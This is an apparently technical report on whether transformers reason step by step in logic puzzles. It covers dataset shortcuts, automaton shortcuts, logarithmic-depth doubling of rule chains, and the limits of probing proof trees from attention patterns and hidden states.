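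The formula reproduces the reported values of k, apart from a small difference in the first row that is probably due to rounding. It also shows why k is so large for combinations of features. The odds that a query is provable are p / (1 − p), or about 10, 39 and 110 to 1 in the three rows, and k equals (1 + odds) / 2. If provable and unprovable problems are equally common overall, and two features provide independent evidence about the answer, their odds multiply, and k grows almost as fast.

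Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential. Three data points are too few to establish that, and overlapping features like these add less than independent ones would. But the figures are lower bounds, because each is for a single combination of values, and a balanced dataset needs enough problems for every combination. Some combinations can't be balanced by any amount of sampling. For example, if all the statements in a problem are facts, the query is always provable, so there are no unprovable problems to find.

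### Can a dataset be free of such features?

Even a researcher with unlimited computing power would have to decide which features to remove. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. A dataset with all four pairs of bits is balanced for single bits, because neither bit predicts the answer by itself, but the pair still determines the answer completely. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding a copy of each with the wrong answer, which would leave nothing to learn.

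The full text of a logic problem determines its answer, so balancing has to stop somewhere between simple counts and the whole problem, and it isn't obvious where. For example, whether the query appears among the facts is easy to check and strongly predicts the answer, but any correct procedure has to check it too. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still leave enough to learn from.

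In 3-SAT, surface statistics can still help predict the answer after researchers balance the most obvious count, the number of clauses. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) generated 21,000 random formulas with 100 to 600 variables, choosing the number of clauses so that about half had a solution. They then trained a classifier on 61 features that are quick to compute and cannot solve the formula. It was right about 70% to 75% of the time.

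Two of the features were almost as good as all 61. One measures how unevenly the variables occur in plain and negated form, which only takes counting. The other comes from an easier version of the problem in which variables can take values between 0 and 1. A decision tree with three leaves, trained on these two features and only on formulas with 100 variables, scored above 65% at every size, including 600 variables, where a specialised solver typically needed ten hours per formula.

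Listing statistical features and balancing each one therefore can't guarantee that a logic dataset is free of statistical shortcuts. An unlisted feature, or a combination of listed ones, may still predict the answer.

A model trained on such data need not use these statistics. Enström and colleagues also trained a BART model on single proof steps. At each step, it named the next applicable rule or gave the verdict, inside a loop like the one in ProofWriter's step-by-step variant. Although its training problems came from the same biased datasets, this system scored above 99% at every depth on RP, LP and RP_balance, whichever of them it was trained on. The number of rules in a problem helps little in choosing the next one. However, a program outside the model keeps track of the proof, so the result doesn't show that a model trained to answer directly could avoid the shortcut.

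Models also seem to differ in how much they rely on the same giveaway. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined their generated benchmark, where the answer can be true, false or uncertain. When the answer is "uncertain", they took the query from outside the argument, which unintentionally left it with few words in common with the text. A rule based on word overlap and negation phrases scores 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

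On the questions that this rule gets wrong, GPT-5.5 scores 5.6 points lower than on the whole benchmark, and the older Llama3-70B scores 15.5 points lower. Human participants scored 4.8 points higher on these questions, so the models' lower scores may not be due to the questions being harder. That comparison is suggestive at most, because there were only 126 human answers in total.

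## What is an automaton shortcut?

Balancing a dataset can weaken statistical shortcuts, but it doesn't stop a model from computing the right answer in fewer steps than rule-chaining takes. Liu and colleagues studied this second kind of shortcut in automata, which are much simpler than logic puzzles, and could prove how few layers a transformer needs to simulate them. The idea applies well to rules with one premise, but not to rules with several.

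### Semiautomata and shortcuts

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every combination of a state and an input. If q(t) is the state after t inputs and σ(t) is the input at step t, then

q(t) = δ(q(t − 1), σ(t))

Each state depends on the one before it, so the obvious way to find the hundredth state is to compute the first 99. A recurrent neural network, such as an LSTM, does this naturally because it reads one input at a time and updates an internal state after each. A transformer could do the same with one layer per transition, but it would then need as many layers as inputs.

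In Liu and colleagues' terms, a network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it gives the correct states for every possible sequence of T inputs. A shortcut is a family of networks, one for each T, that simulate the semiautomaton with depth o(T). This means that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows, so a depth of log T qualifies but a depth of T/2 doesn't.

The definition alone would also allow useless solutions, such as a very wide network that stores the answer for every possible input. For 100 bits, that means 2^100 entries. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width, roughly the number of units in a layer, stays manageable as T grows.

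### Parity in three ways

The parity machine has two states, 0 for an even number of 1s so far and 1 for an odd number. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 switches it. For example, the string 10110110 contains five 1s, so the machine ends in state 1.

The machine starts in state 0 and passes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. It ends in state 1, so the number of 1s in the input is odd. This takes eight transitions, and none of them can start before the previous one has finished.

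Pairwise composition treats each input as a function on states. The input 0 is "keep" and the input 1 is "flip". Two of these functions in a row always amount to another "keep" or "flip", since two flips cancel out. One can therefore combine neighbours without knowing what state the machine is in:

| Round | Functions that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, flip, keep |
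| 1 | flip, keep, flip, flip |
| 2 | flip, keep |
| 3 | flip |

The whole string amounts to one flip, which changes the starting state from 0 to 1. Eight inputs need three rounds, a thousand need ten, and T inputs need log₂ T, rounded up. The table gives only the final state, but a transformer can compute all the intermediate states in the same number of layers. In the first layer, every position combines its function with the one held one position earlier. In the second layer, it uses the function two positions back, and in the third, the function four positions back. Attention fetches the earlier function, and the small network at each position combines the two.

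Counting needs only one layer. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the bits so far, which gives their average, and an extra padding token corrects the weights so that the result is proportional to the number of 1s. At the last position of the example, the count is 5. The small network then looks up whether 5 is odd. Its standard units have no built-in way to take a remainder, so it has to store "0 is even, 1 is odd, 2 is even" and so on, up to the largest count it will receive.

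All three methods are correct on every string up to the length they were built for, but they differ in how many intermediate values are possible. The step-by-step method handles only two states and pairwise composition only two functions, while counting can produce T + 1 different totals.

### Which machines have shortcuts?

Pairwise composition works for every semiautomaton. Each input defines a table that lists the next state for each current state, and combining two such tables gives another table of the same size. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer with log₂ T layers, rounded up, can simulate any semiautomaton on sequences of length T. The width it needs grows with the square of the number of states.

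Their construction uses different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, remove this limitation, at least for deciding whether a machine ends in an accepting state. Their transformer repeats the same block of layers about log₂ T times, so one set of weights works for inputs of any length.

Parity allows an even shallower solution because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Many machines for which order does matter also have solutions whose depth does not grow with T. One example is a car on a circular road that obeys two commands, "advance" and "reverse direction". Advancing and then reversing leaves the car in a different place than reversing and then advancing. But the direction at any moment depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is odd, which is parity again. Once the network has computed the direction at every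 moment, it can turn each "advance" into +1 or −1 and add them all up at once.

The general result rests on the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that every finite semiautomaton can be built from simpler ones, each taking inputs that depend on the states of those before it. Liu and colleagues call a semiautomaton solvable if it can be built from only two kinds of part: counters that wrap around, like parity or a clock, and memory units that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind. The number of parts depends on the semiautomaton, not on the length of the input, so any solvable semiautomaton can be simulated by a transformer whose depth doesn't grow with the input.

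The standard example of a machine that is not solvable keeps track of the order of five objects as someone rearranges them. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can simulate such machines on long inputs unless TC0 = NC1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with gates that take majority votes over any number of inputs. NC1 allows logarithmic depth, but only simple gates with a fixed number of inputs. Whether the two classes are equal is a major open question, and the usual conjecture is that they are not. If they are indeed different, logarithmic depth is the best a transformer can do on these machines.

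### Do trained transformers find these solutions?

The theorems only show that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata. The models received random sequences of 100 inputs and had to give the state after each input. Each machine had more than 10^30 possible sequences, so the models could not have memorised them all. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs at some depth produced a model that got more than 99% of the states right.

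The table shows some of the results as percentages, with the median run in brackets. An even rearrangement is one that an even number of swaps can produce.

| Machine | 2 layers | 7 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 99.8 (83.0) | 100 (84.8) | 100 (99.3) |
| Walk along nine squares with a wall at each end | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | 35.4 (30.4) | 90.9 (60.0) | 100 (98.5) |
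| Even rearrangements of five objects | 23.1 (18.7) | 100 (77.2) | 100 (100) |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 11.8 (11.0) | 32.8 (29.4) | 99.9 (99.1) |

Transformers can learn shortcuts, but they don't do so reliably. In half of the seven-layer parity runs, the model got more than 15% of the states wrong, even though one layer can solve the problem exactly. Adding layers doesn't always help. On a machine that tracks three parities at once, the best run scored 100% with five layers but only 80.6% with sixteen.

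The successful models had at most 16 layers for 100 inputs, so they can't be making one transition per layer. It is much less clear what they do instead. The even rearrangements of five objects are not solvable, and the models first reached 100% on them with seven layers, exactly the number that pairwise composition needs for 100 inputs. But the rearrangements of four objects are solvable, and they took more layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the five-object machine, though larger, may be easier to learn because its states give the model more information about its mistakes. They did not try to distinguish constant-depth from logarithmic-depth solutions.

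They did find signs of a particular method for the walk along nine squares. A step into a wall has no effect, so simply adding up the moves gives the wrong position. In theory, two layers are still enough for any number of squares. One adds up the moves, and the other finds the walker's latest visit to a wall, because only the moves after that visit matter. In a trained four-layer model, some attention heads in the first layer spread their weight evenly, as adding requires, and some in the last layer put it on the latest visits to a wall.

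Merrill and Sabharwal provide better evidence of logarithmic scaling. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 even rearrangements of five objects, and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. That length doubled with about every 4.8 layers added. A model making one transition per layer would gain only about five positions from five more layers. Their models needed more layers than Liu and colleagues' for the same length, perhaps because any of the 60 even rearrangements could occur as an input, while Liu and colleagues used only three.

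### How a correct method becomes a statistical shortcut

Liu and colleagues then trained parity models on 40-bit strings, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and varied how often 1s appeared in the test strings. The transformers' accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the training strings, while an LSTM stayed perfect. The same happened when the test strings were longer than 40 bits.

The researchers suspected that the transformers were counting the 1s. A model that counts them and looks up the parity of the total would have trouble with totals that are rare in training. Only about one in 1,500 random 40-bit strings has fewer than 10 or more than 30 ones. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, a string has 36 ones on average, but only about one in 11 million training strings has that many, so the model would have had almost no chance to learn the parity of 36. When Liu and colleagues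 sorted the test strings by the number of 1s, accuracy fell as the number moved away from 20.

The models did worse on low counts than on high ones, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this account, since low counts are common near the start of training strings, where the model also has to give the state. Liu and colleagues think the models had tied the count to the position, so that a low count late in the string was unfamiliar. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped a good deal with low counts, which supports this explanation. Tying the count to the position would also make sense for a network whose attention computes the proportion of 1s, since it needs the position to turn that proportion into a count.

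This is how Liu and colleagues link the two meanings of "shortcut". The count is an intermediate quantity that the step-by-step method never uses, and training covers its values unevenly. The LSTM doesn't have this problem because it can work with just two states and two inputs, and almost any training string contains all four of the resulting transitions.

Composing keeps and flips in pairs also involves only four combinations, so a shortcut doesn't have to be fragile. Liu and colleagues suggest that this construction may help researchers find shortcuts that survive a distribution shift.

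The parity results also make the failures on logic puzzles harder to interpret. Models fail when the sampling changes whether they rely on the number of rules in a puzzle, which only correlates with the answer, or the number of 1s in a string, which determines it. A drop in accuracy under a distribution shift therefore doesn't show whether a model was using a correlation or had incompletely learned a sound method. Sorting the errors by an intermediate quantity the model may compute, as Liu and colleagues did with the count of 1s, is more informative.

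They also got transformers to learn the step-by-step method. The model wrote down each state before reading the next input, and a built-in bias directed its attention to recent tokens. With both changes it matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy but lost the speed of a parallel solution. Writing down the states without the bias brought no improvement on longer strings, presumably because the model could keep counting instead of using the states it had written.

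### Doubling along a chain of rules

Rules with one premise compose in much the same way as keeps and flips. Suppose that A is a fact and that eight rules form a chain:

A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I

Forward chaining needs eight rounds to prove I. Merging neighbouring rules is faster:

1. The first round produces A → C, C → E, E → G and G → I.
2. The second produces A → E and E → I.
3. The third produces A → I.

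Applying this last rule to the fact A proves I. Each round doubles the length of the chain that a single rule covers, so a chain of length k takes about log₂ k rounds. A transformer that merges all neighbouring rules at once also produces unneeded but harmless rules, such as B → D. The method proves I without establishing that B or D is true.

Trained transformers do learn to double the number of steps they can follow with each added layer. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) used a task in which each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol right after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the first hop goes from the final *a* to the *b* after the previous *a*. The second goes from that *b* to the *c* after the previous *b*, so two hops give *c*. The researchers proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers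 are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. In their experiments, models with four layers did well on up to 4 hops, models with five on up to 8, and models with six on up to 16, the largest number tested. The models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results used in the proof.

In a logic puzzle, a statement can be a premise of several rules, so the rules form a branching network instead of a chain. Doubling still works if every rule has one premise. Solving the puzzle then means determining whether a path leads from some fact to the query, a problem computer scientists call graph connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that records, for every pair of points, whether a path of length 1 connects them, then whether a path of length up to 2 does, then up to 4, and so on. For a graph with n points, the transformer has 18 + 2·log₂ n layers,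 with the logarithm rounded up.

For 30 statements, the maximum in SimpleLogic, that comes to 28 layers. Zhang and colleagues' hand-set BERT needs only 8 layers for six rounds of ordinary forward chaining. These are two particular constructions, and a trained model may find one that needs fewer layers, but the comparison shows that doubling saves layers mainly on long chains. Training may also fail to find the doubling construction. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that transformers have more difficulty learning connectivity as the graphs get larger.

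### Why several premises change the problem

Merging two rules that have one premise each gives another rule with one premise. When rules have more premises, merging produces longer rules. If every rule has two premises, a merged rule that spans two levels can have four, and one that spans three levels can have eight. The number of merged rules grows even faster. If two rules conclude each statement, there are 2 ways to prove a given statement from one level down, 2 · 2² = 8 ways from two levels down and 2 · 8² = 128 from three. Vompa and Tammet describe the same growth and argue that choosing only the useful merges is itself intractable in general.

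Complexity theory makes it unlikely that a general method could avoid merging altogether. A problem is P-complete if computers can solve it in polynomial time and every other such problem reduces to it by a simple translation. *Logicbreaks* (2024) explains that deciding whether a statement follows from rules of this kind is equivalent to Horn satisfiability, a well-known P-complete problem. Horn satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses can all hold at once, where the clauses can include constraints such as "not both a and b" as well as rules. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) turns constraints into rules by adding a statement called "false", so this example becomes a ∧ b → false. The clauses contradict each other exactly when "false" is provable.

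A fast parallel method for P-complete problems would give one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, a conjecture called NC ≠ P. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that if this conjecture is true, no transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically can decide Horn satisfiability. This limit applies to the hardest problems as they grow, so it doesn't rule out shallow solutions for puzzles with short proofs, such as those in SimpleLogic, or for most puzzles that a random generator produces.

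Applying rules is itself a semiautomaton, so the limit at first seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' theorems. They do not discuss this case, and this derivation is the report's own. The state is the set of statements proved so far, and each input is a rule. If the state contains the rule's whole body, the transition adds the rule's head. Otherwise nothing changes. With n statements there are 2^n possible states. Going through the list of rules n times proves everything provable, since every pass adds at least one statement until nothing more follows.

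This machine is solvable. Its transitions never remove a statement, so it can't return to a state it has left, whereas repeated flips cycle between odd and even. In algebraic terms, it contains only trivial groups, so the Krohn-Rhodes construction needs memory units but no counters. A transformer can therefore simulate it with a depth that doesn't depend on how many rules the machine applies.

But that depth depends on the number of states, |Q|. Liu and colleagues' bound grows as |Q|² · log |Q|. The eight statements of the running example give 256 states, so the bound is about 500,000 layers, ignoring a constant factor. For 30 statements it exceeds 10^19. Ordinary forward chaining needs at most 8 rounds for the first puzzle and 30 for the second. The logarithmic-depth theorem doesn't help here either, because its width grows as |Q|², which is about 10^18 for 30 statements. The theorems don't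 conflict with the P-completeness result, because they keep the machine fixed while the input gets longer, and a larger puzzle is a larger machine.

The same view explains why rules with one premise are easier. Their effect on a set of proved statements can be worked out from their effect on each statement separately. A 30 × 30 table of yes-or-no entries can therefore describe any sequence of such rules, and combining two tables gives another of the same size. This doesn't work for the rule *evil ∧ sad → lonely*, because the rule proves *lonely* only when *evil* and *sad* are both proved. A complete table would then need an entry for each of the roughly one billion possible sets of statements.

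Vompa and Tammet's experiments suggest that trained models are subject to the same difference. They trained transformers on RP problems whose rules had one to three premises, with training methods designed to discourage statistical shortcuts. They then tested them on RP problems in which every rule had the same number of premises. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one size of model at depth 5:

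| Layers | One premise | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 |
| 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

Four layers are too few for five rounds of forward chaining at one round per layer, but they are enough for doubling. The four-layer model does far better with one-premise rules than with three-premise rules. Vompa and Tammet also used a probe to read off the answer after each layer of an eight-layer model. With one-premise rules, the probe found the correct answer for most problems after about as many layers as the logarithm of the proof depth. With three-premise rules, it needed as many layers as the proof depth itself. They take this as support for merging with one-premise rules and forward chaining with three-premise rules, and conclude that a model need not learn a single algorithm.

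Neither method explains the two-layer model's accuracy. With one merge per layer, the model could cover chains of at most four rules, yet it correctly answers 84% of the one-premise problems of depth 5. Some of its accuracy probably comes from statistical features that the training methods did not remove.

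## How was a proof tree read from attention patterns?

Accuracy gives only indirect evidence about how a model reaches its answers. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in attention patterns. They reasoned that if a model works through a problem step by step, its attention should contain a trace of the correct proof tree. They built a tool called MechanisticProbe to recover that tree and report that it succeeded for most examples.

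### From millions of weights to a short list per statement

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention pattern. With L layers, H heads per layer and T tokens, a model produces L · H · T² attention weights. For LLaMA 7B, the larger of the two models that Hou and colleagues studied, a text of 100 tokens gives millions. They also wanted a simple classifier, because a powerful one might learn to solve the puzzles itself. So they reduced the data in four steps:

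1. Keep only the attention from the last token, since the model produces its answer at that position.
2. Average over all the heads in a layer.
3. For problems in English, treat each statement as one unit by averaging over its tokens. The whole question takes the place of the last token, and only the largest value among its tokens counts.
4. Drop the layers whose attention the model can do without. This left 14, 17 or 19 of LLaMA's 32 layers, depending on the version and the task.

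(The printed formula for the third step takes the largest value over the statement's tokens too. But the text explains that this would fail to separate statements that share many words.)

What remains is one number per layer for each statement, which measures roughly how strongly the question attends to it. Two classifiers work with these numbers. The first predicts whether a statement is useful, meaning that it belongs to the proof tree. The second receives only the useful statements and predicts the height of each. If V is the set of useful statements, G the tree and A the reduced attention, then

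P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

Rules are also nodes in these trees. If the query in the running example were *evil*, the fact *smart* would have height 0 and the rule *smart → evil* would have height 1. The heights are enough to rebuild the tree because every tree in the data has only one node at each height above 0.

Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers. They store labelled examples, find the ones whose numbers are most similar to those of a new statement, and give the statement the most common label among them.

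### The score

Even a network with random weights produces attention patterns that vary with the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible-looking explanations of such networks. Hou and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on a randomly initialised copy of each model as well, and defined

score = (F1 of the model − F1 of the random copy) / (1 − F1 of the random copy)

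F1 combines the fraction of statements given a label that deserve it with the fraction of statements deserving the label that get it. Hou and colleagues average F1 over the labels, so that the few useful statements count as much as the many useless ones. The score rescales this average so that 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random copy's, and 1 means perfect classification. For example, on ProofWriter problems with four statements, fine-tuned LLaMA reached an F1 of 0.805 for usefulness and the random copy reached 0.624, which gives a score of (0.805 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624), or 0.48.

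### What the probe recovered

The first task was to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The leaves of the tree are the k smallest numbers, and the root is the k-th smallest. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8, and all eight models were more than 91% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored 77 to 94 for usefulness and 88 to 98 for height. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 solved none of the problems, and its highest scores were 26 for usefulness and 21 for height.

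For ProofWriter they used LLaMA in two versions. One saw four solved examples in its prompt, and the other had its attention weights fine-tuned on the task. The table shows the results for problems of depth 1, again from 0 to 100:

| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | Usefulness, four examples | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, four examples | Height, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
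| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

The fine-tuned model answered every problem correctly at every size, yet its usefulness score fell from 48 to 17. At 24 statements, the F1 behind that score is 0.573. If two of the 24 are useful, labeling every statement useless would give an F1 of about 0.48, so the probe finds few of the useful ones. GPT-2 scored higher, at 26, on the number task, which it could not solve. The tasks differ, but a model clearly doesn't need a working procedure to score 17.

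The height scores stay high, but they depend on a classifier that is given the useful statements in advance. For large problems, the probe can order the useful statements once they have been identified, but it mostly can't identify them itself. With only two statements, both useful, even the random copy's attention gave perfect heights, so the score formula becomes 0/0, although the published table lists a score of 100.

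The pattern reversed on school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. With four examples in the prompt, LLaMA scored above 96 for usefulness but only 62 for height at depth 1 and 53 at depth 2. It answered about 56% of the questions correctly, so near-perfect usefulness scores don't guarantee correct answers either.

Hou and colleagues also gave the classifiers only the first few layers, then added the others one by one. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, the usefulness score was high almost from the start, while the height score stayed low until layer 10 of 12. They infer that the model first finds the k smallest numbers and then selects the k-th, although any model that copies its answer from the list must attend to the k-th smallest number at some point. In LLaMA with four examples, the usefulness score levelled off at layer 2 and the height score rose until the middle layers.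 The probe recognised statements at height 0 in earlier layers than those at height 1, which is the order in which forward chaining would use them.

Results from a harder version of the number task fit the two-step account fairly well. With 64 numbers and k up to 32, accuracy fell to about 15%. The usefulness score stayed above 30, but the height score dropped to 0 around k = 20, which suggests that the second step failed first.

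### Does the model use the tree?

Hou and colleagues point out that attention can contain information that has no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, they removed attention heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2 models. Some heads focus on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, and others on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank sharply reduced accuracy. Accuracy barely changed when they removed the 40% most focused on position, or even 90% when k = 1. Because the tree depends on rank and not on position, they conclude that their scores and the model's performance are causally related.

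But the correct answer also depends only on rank. Any successful method, even one that goes straight to the k-th smallest number without first collecting the smaller ones, needs heads that are sensitive to rank. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs information about rank, but not whether it follows the two steps of the tree.

For ProofWriter, the evidence is correlational. In each of 2,048 trials, Hou and colleagues drew 64 to 128 problems at random and measured LLaMA's accuracy and both scores with four examples in the prompt. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the usefulness score. Larger problems lower both accuracy and the height score, so some of the height score's correlation may come from the mix of problem sizes in each sample. But size is unlikely to explain all of it, because the usefulness score falls even more steeply with size and correlates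 much less with accuracy.

Hou and colleagues then corrupted one useless statement in each problem by changing it to "That … is false", which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with a height score below 0.7 and rose by around 4% in samples with high scores. They interpret this as a sign that the model is more robust when its attention encodes the correct tree. The rise is odd, since a model that ignored useless statements would show no change.

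The paper states in one passage that language models "indeed reason mechanistically", but concludes only that they "may indeed" be doing so.

### Trees with a single rule

Hou and colleagues kept only ProofWriter problems with trees of depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data. They left out deeper problems because nobody knew which of the possible trees LLaMA would use. Their example has three statements: "Erin is cold", "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white". A model could prove that Erin is white by applying the rules in order. It could also first merge the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white", as the doubling method does, which corresponds to a different tree.

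This decision removed every ProofWriter problem in which one rule uses the conclusion of another. The recovered trees therefore contain no rule-chaining. They consist of facts at height 0 and a rule at height 1, so the height classifier may only need to tell facts from rules.

Hou and colleagues did not run a similar head-pruning experiment on ProofWriter. They did remove LLaMA's attention layer by layer there, but only to find layers that the model didn't need.

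They also never applied the probe to a model known to use a statistical shortcut, such as Zhang and colleagues' RP-trained BERT. They compared against random networks and a GPT-2 that couldn't do the task, which shows that a successful model's attention differs from an unsuccessful one's. A model that succeeds by a shortcut might also differ from an unsuccessful one in the same way.

### Later attempts

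Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, extended the approach to longer ProofWriter proofs, with up to five levels above the premises. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that several later steps can use the same conclusion. The researchers read the proof from hidden states instead of attention, as Vompa and Tammet did for provability. They appended each statement of the proof to the problem in turn and averaged the model's hidden states over that statement. Linear probes then predicted the statement's depth in the proof, its distance from other statements and which of them it connects to directly.

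In Qwen3-14B, these predictions were best around layer 25. They were much worse when the model saw the statement without the problem, when the probes received only word features, and when the researchers shuffled the labels. So the hidden states reflect how a statement relates to the rest of the problem. But the probes, like Hou and colleagues' height classifier, received only statements from the correct proof, and here these included the intermediate conclusions. Zhong and colleagues tested neither an untrained network nor a model known to use a shortcut.

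They also looked at how recoverable the graph was while the model wrote out its solution. At the start, the graph was about equally recoverable for problems the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. A difference between the two groups appeared only as the model wrote.

In a further experiment, the researchers shifted the hidden states of Qwen3-4B slightly towards the correct graph. Among 363 new continuations of originally wrong solutions, the number of correct answers rose from 47 to 63 with one shift and to 73 with three. The only comparison was with no shift, so a random shift of the same size might also have corrected some answers. The researchers also needed the correct proof to compute the direction of the shift, which may therefore have given the model information it lacked.

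Other researchers did compare their interventions with random ones:

- Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, asked models for paths through small trees described in the prompt and found directions in the hidden states that encode depth and distance. Removing directions found in this way cost a 14-billion-parameter chat model 33.8 points on arithmetic word problems, compared with 6.2 for random directions. In a reasoning model of the same size, the losses were 5.5 and 2.7 points.
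- Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied proofs that models write out. For each type of decision, such as which rule to apply next, about 3% of the heads restored most of the original behaviour when patched into a corrupted run. Disabling the heads they identified sharply lowered accuracy on ProofWriter, while disabling equally many random heads had little effect.

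Neither result shows that a model builds a proof tree before giving a direct answer. In the first study, the prompt for the main task includes the tree, and in the second, the model writes down every step.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied direct answers to one- and two-step problems. Disrupting the facts had the most effect in early layers, disrupting the logical expressions in middle layers, and disrupting the query in late layers. This order remained when the expressions came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. It is consistent with Hou and colleagues' layer results, but it is much less specific than a proof tree.

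Attention is also weak evidence of causation. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) infers a small transformer's search strategy from its last token's attention, treating nearly even attention to the edges of a graph as a sign of parallel search. *Thought Anchors* (2025) cautions that attention weights do not measure causality. Its experiments therefore block all attention to one sentence of a written solution at a time and measure the effect on later sentences.

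Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, combined attention with interventions, without needing a tree in advance. They trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph, which is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof whose rules each have one premise. For each problem, they changed the attention weights one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. They then used activation patching to work out what information each one depended on, and reconstructed the computation from these dependencies.

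The analysis found that the trained models built up the set of points reachable from each point in the graph, rather than the proof tree. Each layer merged overlapping sets, much like the doubling method for chains of rules. This account explained almost all the examples in the trained models, and the analysis did not find the same computation in an untrained model.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control, a trained model that solves the task without the proposed mechanism. The paper examined Coconut, a model that feeds its hidden states back in as "thoughts" instead of writing out steps. Earlier researchers had interpreted these thoughts as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Aswal and colleagues trained a second model on the same schedule but replaced the fed-back states with learned tokens.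 This second model showed the same search pattern and solved 95.4% of the graph problems, compared with Coconut's 98.0%. When they removed the thoughts from Coconut, it still solved 97.8%.

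## How can a shortcut leave a structure that looks like a proof tree?

The text of a logic puzzle fixes its proof tree, because the rules determine which statements support which and the listed facts determine where the branches end. A model that represents the text in any detail will therefore hold much of the information in the tree, even if it never derives anything. Aswal and colleagues' control model showed the pattern of a breadth-first search without the mechanism that was supposed to carry it out. A proof tree can appear in a similar way, through at least five possible routes. Researchers have observed some of these in trained models and have only argued for others.

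### Following names back from the query

A model could connect statements by the words they share, without checking whether any premise holds. Consider an invented scorer that works as follows:

1. It marks the query.
2. It finds every rule that concludes a marked statement and marks that rule's premises one level lower.
3. It repeats this until every branch reaches a fact or a statement that no rule concludes. These are the end points.
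4. It answers "provable" if more than 60% of the end points are facts.

In the running example, the scorer marks *tired*, then *lonely* and *kind*, then *evil*, *sad* and *brave*, and finally the premises of *evil* and *sad*. The four end points are *smart* under *evil*, *smart* and *cautious* under *sad*, and *brave* under *kind*. Three of them are facts, so the scorer answers "provable". In the twin, *brave* replaces *cautious* under *sad*, the share of facts drops to two out of four, and the scorer answers "unprovable". It gets both problems right, although they form a minimal pair.

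It fails on a third problem, which is the twin with *brave → kind* replaced by *smart ∧ cautious ∧ brave → kind*:

| Problem | End points that are facts | Scorer's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3 of 4 | provable | provable |
| Twin | 2 of 4 | unprovable | unprovable |
| Twin with the longer rule for *kind* | 4 of 6 | provable | unprovable |

Both ways of reaching *tired* still require *brave*, which nothing proves. The longer rule adds two facts to the end points, which raises the average but doesn't make the rule any more usable.

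In the third problem, as in the first, the scorer marks every premise one level below the statement it would support. If a transformer marked one level per layer, a probe could recover these levels from its hidden states, and for the running example they would include the whole proof tree. The scorer also marks *kind* and *brave*, which are not in the proof, but a probe that receives only the statements in the correct proof would not detect these extra marks.

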